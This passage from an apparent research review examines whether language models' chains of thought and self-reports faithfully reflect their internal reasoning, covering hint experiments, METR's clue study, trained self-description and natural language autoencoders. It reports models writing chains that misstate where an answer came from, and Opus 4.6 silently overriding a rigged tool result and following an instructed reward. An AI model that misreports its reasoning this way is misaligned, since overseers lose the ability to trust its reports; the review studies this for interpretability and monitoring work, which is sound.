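$$\text{through the chain} = p(\text{no hint}, c_h) - p(\text{no hint}, c).$$

In the second part, the model reads the chain that the hint produced but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions, so the chains influenced the models' answers.

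But Haiku's cosine chain, which misdescribes where the 0.8 came from, would probably pass this test too. A model that reads that the cosine is 0.8 and has to multiply it by 5 will probably answer 4 whether or not it sees the user's suggestion.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains. They take such increases as a sign that the hint is often missing because a single chain is incomplete. However, if a model mentioned the hint at random in just 13% of its chains, the chance would be about the same:

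$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

The model they used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and most of the chains it flagged didn't mention it. Their distinction between leaving something out and getting it wrong is sound, but this experiment adds little support for it.

The reply also doesn't address some of Barez and colleagues' evidence. They describe a chain that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, and later adds 13 to the other sides without comment. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have got the 13 in some way that the chain doesn't describe. This makes the chain misleading as well as incomplete. But Barez and colleagues don't require a chain to match the internal computation step for step, so their position is closer to Zaman and Srivastava's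 than the two titles suggest.

METR makes a different case for chains, arguing that they become informative when a model can't do the task without writing. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 chains where the model couldn't use the clue without writing, the researchers found only three that may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

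This standard is more lenient than the one in most hint experiments. If a clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, a model could write in its chain of thought that the idea came from a dream, work out that 8 × 2 is 16, and add 7 to get 23. METR would count that chain as faithful in a relaxed sense, because it shows the steps even though it misreports where they came from. For someone who wants to know which procedure the model used, an accurate account of the steps is more useful than an accurate account of their source.

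METR acknowledges that the experiment was artificial. The models often ignored the clues, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them, which may also have made the models write more about them. Future models may be able to do longer calculations without writing anything, and fewer tasks would then force them to show their steps.

Haiku's cosine chain fits METR's account, because dividing 4 by 5 is easy enough to do without writing it out. A harder version of the problem could test this. If the user suggested 2,849 and the problem multiplied the cosine by 3,617, Haiku would need to divide 2,849 by 3,617 to find a cosine that fits. It probably couldn't do that accurately in a single pass, so it would have to either write out the division, where a reader could see it, or give a cosine that didn't lead to the suggested answer.

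## Models trained to describe their own decisions

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote. Researchers could instead train a model on correct descriptions of its own processing and test whether it then describes other cases correctly. They would need a process that they know but the model can't guess from common sense.

### Preferences the model was never told

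Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by putting the process into the model themselves. They fine-tuned (trained further) two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth was always choosing between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. A character's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character chose whichever option $o$ had the higher score

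$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that square feet don't swamp everything else. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the intended weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. The reported weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated ones.

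The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those weren't in the conversation. They couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. When the original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report their weights more accurately by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

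The third experiment used new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, so the models had to rely on their own idea of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training the models to report on their decisions raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, because researchers mostly want to know about processes they didn't train into a model. But guesswork is harder to exclude here, because another model might have much the same idea of Jean Valjean's tastes. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to turn ordinary preferences into numbers.

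Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have made it likely to state Macbeth's weights, without that statement depending on anything the model uses to choose.

### Why weights aren't a procedure

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −20 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these. Condo A has values of 0.8 and 0.3, and condo B has 0.5 and 0.8. A model could score each condo separately, getting 48 − 6 = 42 for A and 30 − 16 = 14 for B, and choose A. Or it could compare them one attribute at a time. A's extra floor area is worth 60 × 0.3 = 18 and its lower ceiling is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10, so A wins by 28. The two methods always agree, because

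$$\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_i w_i b_i = \sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i).$$

The two methods go through different intermediate results, though, and a model that truthfully reports weights of 60 and −20 could be using either. It could also be adding up support from many narrow rules instead, as some models may do in arithmetic.

The estimated weights don't establish which inference pattern the model computes, because the statistical method that produces them will return five numbers for almost any set of choices, even those of a buyer who chose by floor area alone unless the two condos were about the same size. The weights therefore describe what the model computes more than how it computes it. They are still much more informative than "I picked the nicer one", because they let a listener predict choices between condos the model hasn't seen.

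### Predicting one's own answers

Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict their own behaviour. Each model read a prompt and, instead of responding to it, answered a question about the response it would give, such as whether that response would be an even number. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples they did significantly better, even on datasets they hadn't trained on. Each model also predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour did, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access.

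However, a model could pass this test by simulating itself, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a person asked whether her answer to 36 + 59 would be odd can silently add the numbers, get 95 and say yes, without knowing anything about how she adds. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that self-simulation can involve privileged access, because an observer may have no other way to find out what the model would answer. But the model only has to identify a property of its answer, so it needn't represent anything about the process that produced it.

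*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. In a test that comes closer to asking about a procedure, the same researchers gave models situations where two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule they would use. All the models did only marginally better than chance. These are old models, and newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that a model that predicts its answers well can still be bad at predicting which rule it will follow.

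According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Belinda Li and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 to describe their own internal features and causal structure, and found that models explained their own internals better than other models could. These descriptions are closer to a report of the procedure a model follows, since causal structure includes which internal states affect which.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this advantage follows from how the models are built and is not evidence of a special capacity to look inward. A model's layers already work with activations in that model's own format, whereas a different model has to learn to translate them. This seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants an accurate report, because a model can be the best source on its own activations without any special capacity.

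### What an outsider could work out

Nisbett and Wilson thought that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Siyuan Song and colleagues applied a similar standard to language models in 2025. Other researchers had found that a model could report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), when Song's team asked the model for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature, and when they asked for a "factual" one, a low temperature, largely regardless of the real setting. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as accurately.

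Song and colleagues also proposed a stricter definition of privileged access, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider can estimate Macbeth's weights from the model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Ten choices would give only a rough estimate of five weights, so the average of ten reports might still be more accurate, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare the two.

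A related objection to Binder's result comes from a study described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The study found that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and that it has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what its similarity to itself explains.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines two other kinds of experiment. In one, researchers label sentences according to a measurement of a model's activations, then ask the model to label new sentences. Llama 3.1 8B can do this, but simple classifiers that used only the input words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

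In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often did, with few false alarms. But they also reported an injected thought when researchers left their activations unchanged and only told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with something. Even with a separate answer option for this case, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from a real injection. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

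Aoki and colleagues tried to remove such cues altogether, although they tested control instead of reporting. They told models to repeat one fixed sentence, so that the wording couldn't affect the results, while trying to raise a score that the researchers secretly computed from the models' activations. Across four models, the effects were small and inconsistent.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

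The evidence is more favourable when researchers ask whether explanations are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects. They did this both with and without the explanation. If their accuracy is $A_0$ without it and $A_1$ with it, the score is

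$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 80% to 84% would score 0.2, because it removes a fifth of the errors.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence against the idea that self-explanations contain only what any outsider could say. It may not satisfy Song's definition, because a model's similarity to itself could again explain the advantage, and a model could simulate its answers to nearby cases.

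A more basic limitation is that the measure can't distinguish between procedures that produce the same answers. The explanation "I added the numbers around the clock" would let a listener predict every answer from either a Clock or a Pizza network, so it would get a perfect score without showing which network had given it.

A failed prediction can be more informative. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A model following that principle would have gone straight both times, so the explanation was probably wrong or left out something important. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled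 all five predicting models.

### Does the report depend on the state?

A report can match an internal state without depending on it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a very simple state, the activation of a single neuron. They fine-tuned small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports closely followed the actual activations.

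The researchers then set the neuron to a random value while the model was running. A model that was reading the neuron should have reported the new value. For neurons in late layers, the reports bore almost no relation to the new value unless the word was at the very end of the text. The model had presumably learned to work out from the text how active the neuron would normally be. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

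When the training included randomly set values, the reports mostly followed the neuron's value. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, where shortcuts learned from English are less likely to work. However, the ability didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training. Researchers would have to find a carry inside a model before they could train the model to report it this way.

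The model might likewise store Macbeth's weights in one place for choosing and in another for talking about them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment on Qwen3-32B and saved versions of the model during training. An early version already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the intended weights and those it used, but the weights it reported correlated only about 0.25 with those it used. In a later version, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report.

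Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned to choose for the same new character, but one started from the early version and the other from the late version. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the models with accurate reports, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49. The average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means both tasks use the parts in the same proportions.

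The researchers suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if they are early enough in the network for its existing ability to put things into words to draw on them. Another experiment supports this. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its weights accurately after ordinary training, but it did much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

These results make it less likely that the accurate models simply stored a separate description of their preferences. The two tasks seem to share the attribute weights, but a model could use those weights either to score each condo separately or to compare the condos one attribute at a time.

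Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a causal link for a different kind of report. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a question would change if someone removed a hint. The labels came from the model's behaviour before this training. The training then changed that behaviour a little, so some labels went out of date. Where the old and new behaviour differed, Qwen's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, whereas a model that had only learned to imitate the labels would have described its old behaviour.

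This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Guo and colleagues then copied activations between questions at many layers and positions. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without that constraint. The explanation therefore seems to reuse the computation that produces the answer. Self-simulation, in which the model silently answers with and without the hint, would have the same effect because it also reuses that computation. The correlation is some evidence that the explanation is about the model's present behaviour, but not that the model can describe the steps behind it.

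### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoid textbook answers by training two copies of a model instead of asking it a question. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the original model in place of a word and writes a short description. The second copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make this estimate accurate.

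If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The score is 1 if the reconstructor rebuilds every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Training on the summaries typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

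The descriptions are self-reports only in a loose sense, because a modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes them. The verbalizer doesn't receive the conversation, which makes it harder for it to give a stock explanation. But it is still a language model, so it can infer a likely topic for the conversation and add details that weren't in the activation.

To test whether a description captures something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, $\tilde h_{\text{orig}}$ and $\tilde h_{\text{edit}}$.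 The researchers then pushed the model's real activation in the direction of the difference:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \tilde h_{\text{edit}} - \tilde h_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in a house of a cat.

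The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made that word more likely. Another of their tests avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but under the model's instructions even numbers earn a reward, and it almost always gives an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions without adding anything about odd numbers. Pushing the activation to match this edit raised the share of odd answers more than a random push did.

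In a third case, the descriptions helped to identify where an answer came from, though not how the model had calculated it. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem.

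### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it reflects the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second with a false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, not because the claim was false. By contrast, the swap of Texas for California in Haiku would have failed if the researchers had been wrong about what the Texas features did.

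The Anthropic researchers' data partly support this objection. Deleting a true claim about the text from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Šekrst and Geld argue that these results are expected if the score rewards claims for being near the right subject, and true claims do better only because they are usually nearest.

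*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more direct test. The researchers trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately false descriptions of the text. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though 99.3% of the second system's claims were still implausible at the end of training. The first system's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, so training didn't make it more truthful either.

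The false descriptions probably worked because they usually named the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the part of the description about the last word explained 67% of the variance. The system for Opus 4.6 produced more accurate descriptions, in which about 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible, but it explained only 61% of the variance. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

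The editing experiments are better evidence. If the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme, and this prediction could have failed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word only selects a different activation, and that steering the model, not the reconstruction score, shows what the activation does. They are right about the score, but researchers can also steer the model, and a description that passes a steering test has the same general kind of support as the Texas step.

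That support covers only the claim the researchers tested with an edit, and the other claims in the same description remain untested. The support also doesn't settle how to describe the state. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state in the reward experiment could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular answer, and that any of these could respond to the push in the same way.

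A perfect description of one activation may also fail to identify the algorithm that uses it. A Clock network and a Pizza network can both place the number 8 at the same point on a circle, but they differ in what they do with it next. A perfect description of that point would be the same for both networks. If a verbalizer's description included that the network was about to multiply the coordinates, that information would have to come from something other than the point's position.

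Descriptions could still help identify a procedure by revealing its intermediate results. For 36 + 59, descriptions that repeatedly mentioned a sum near 92 and a final 5, but never a 15 or a carried 1, would count against the school method. Researchers could then change "a final 5" to "a final 6" in a description and check whether the answer becomes 96. However, each of Anthropic's systems reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it could miss steps that happen elsewhere.

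They could also test Šekrst and Geld's objection by editing only the explanatory part of a description. Suppose the description says the sum is near 92 and the model will combine this estimate with the last digit. The researchers could change the second half to say the model will ignore the estimate. If the model still answered 95 however hard they pushed in the direction of this edit, the experiment would not support the original claim about combining, even if that claim were true.
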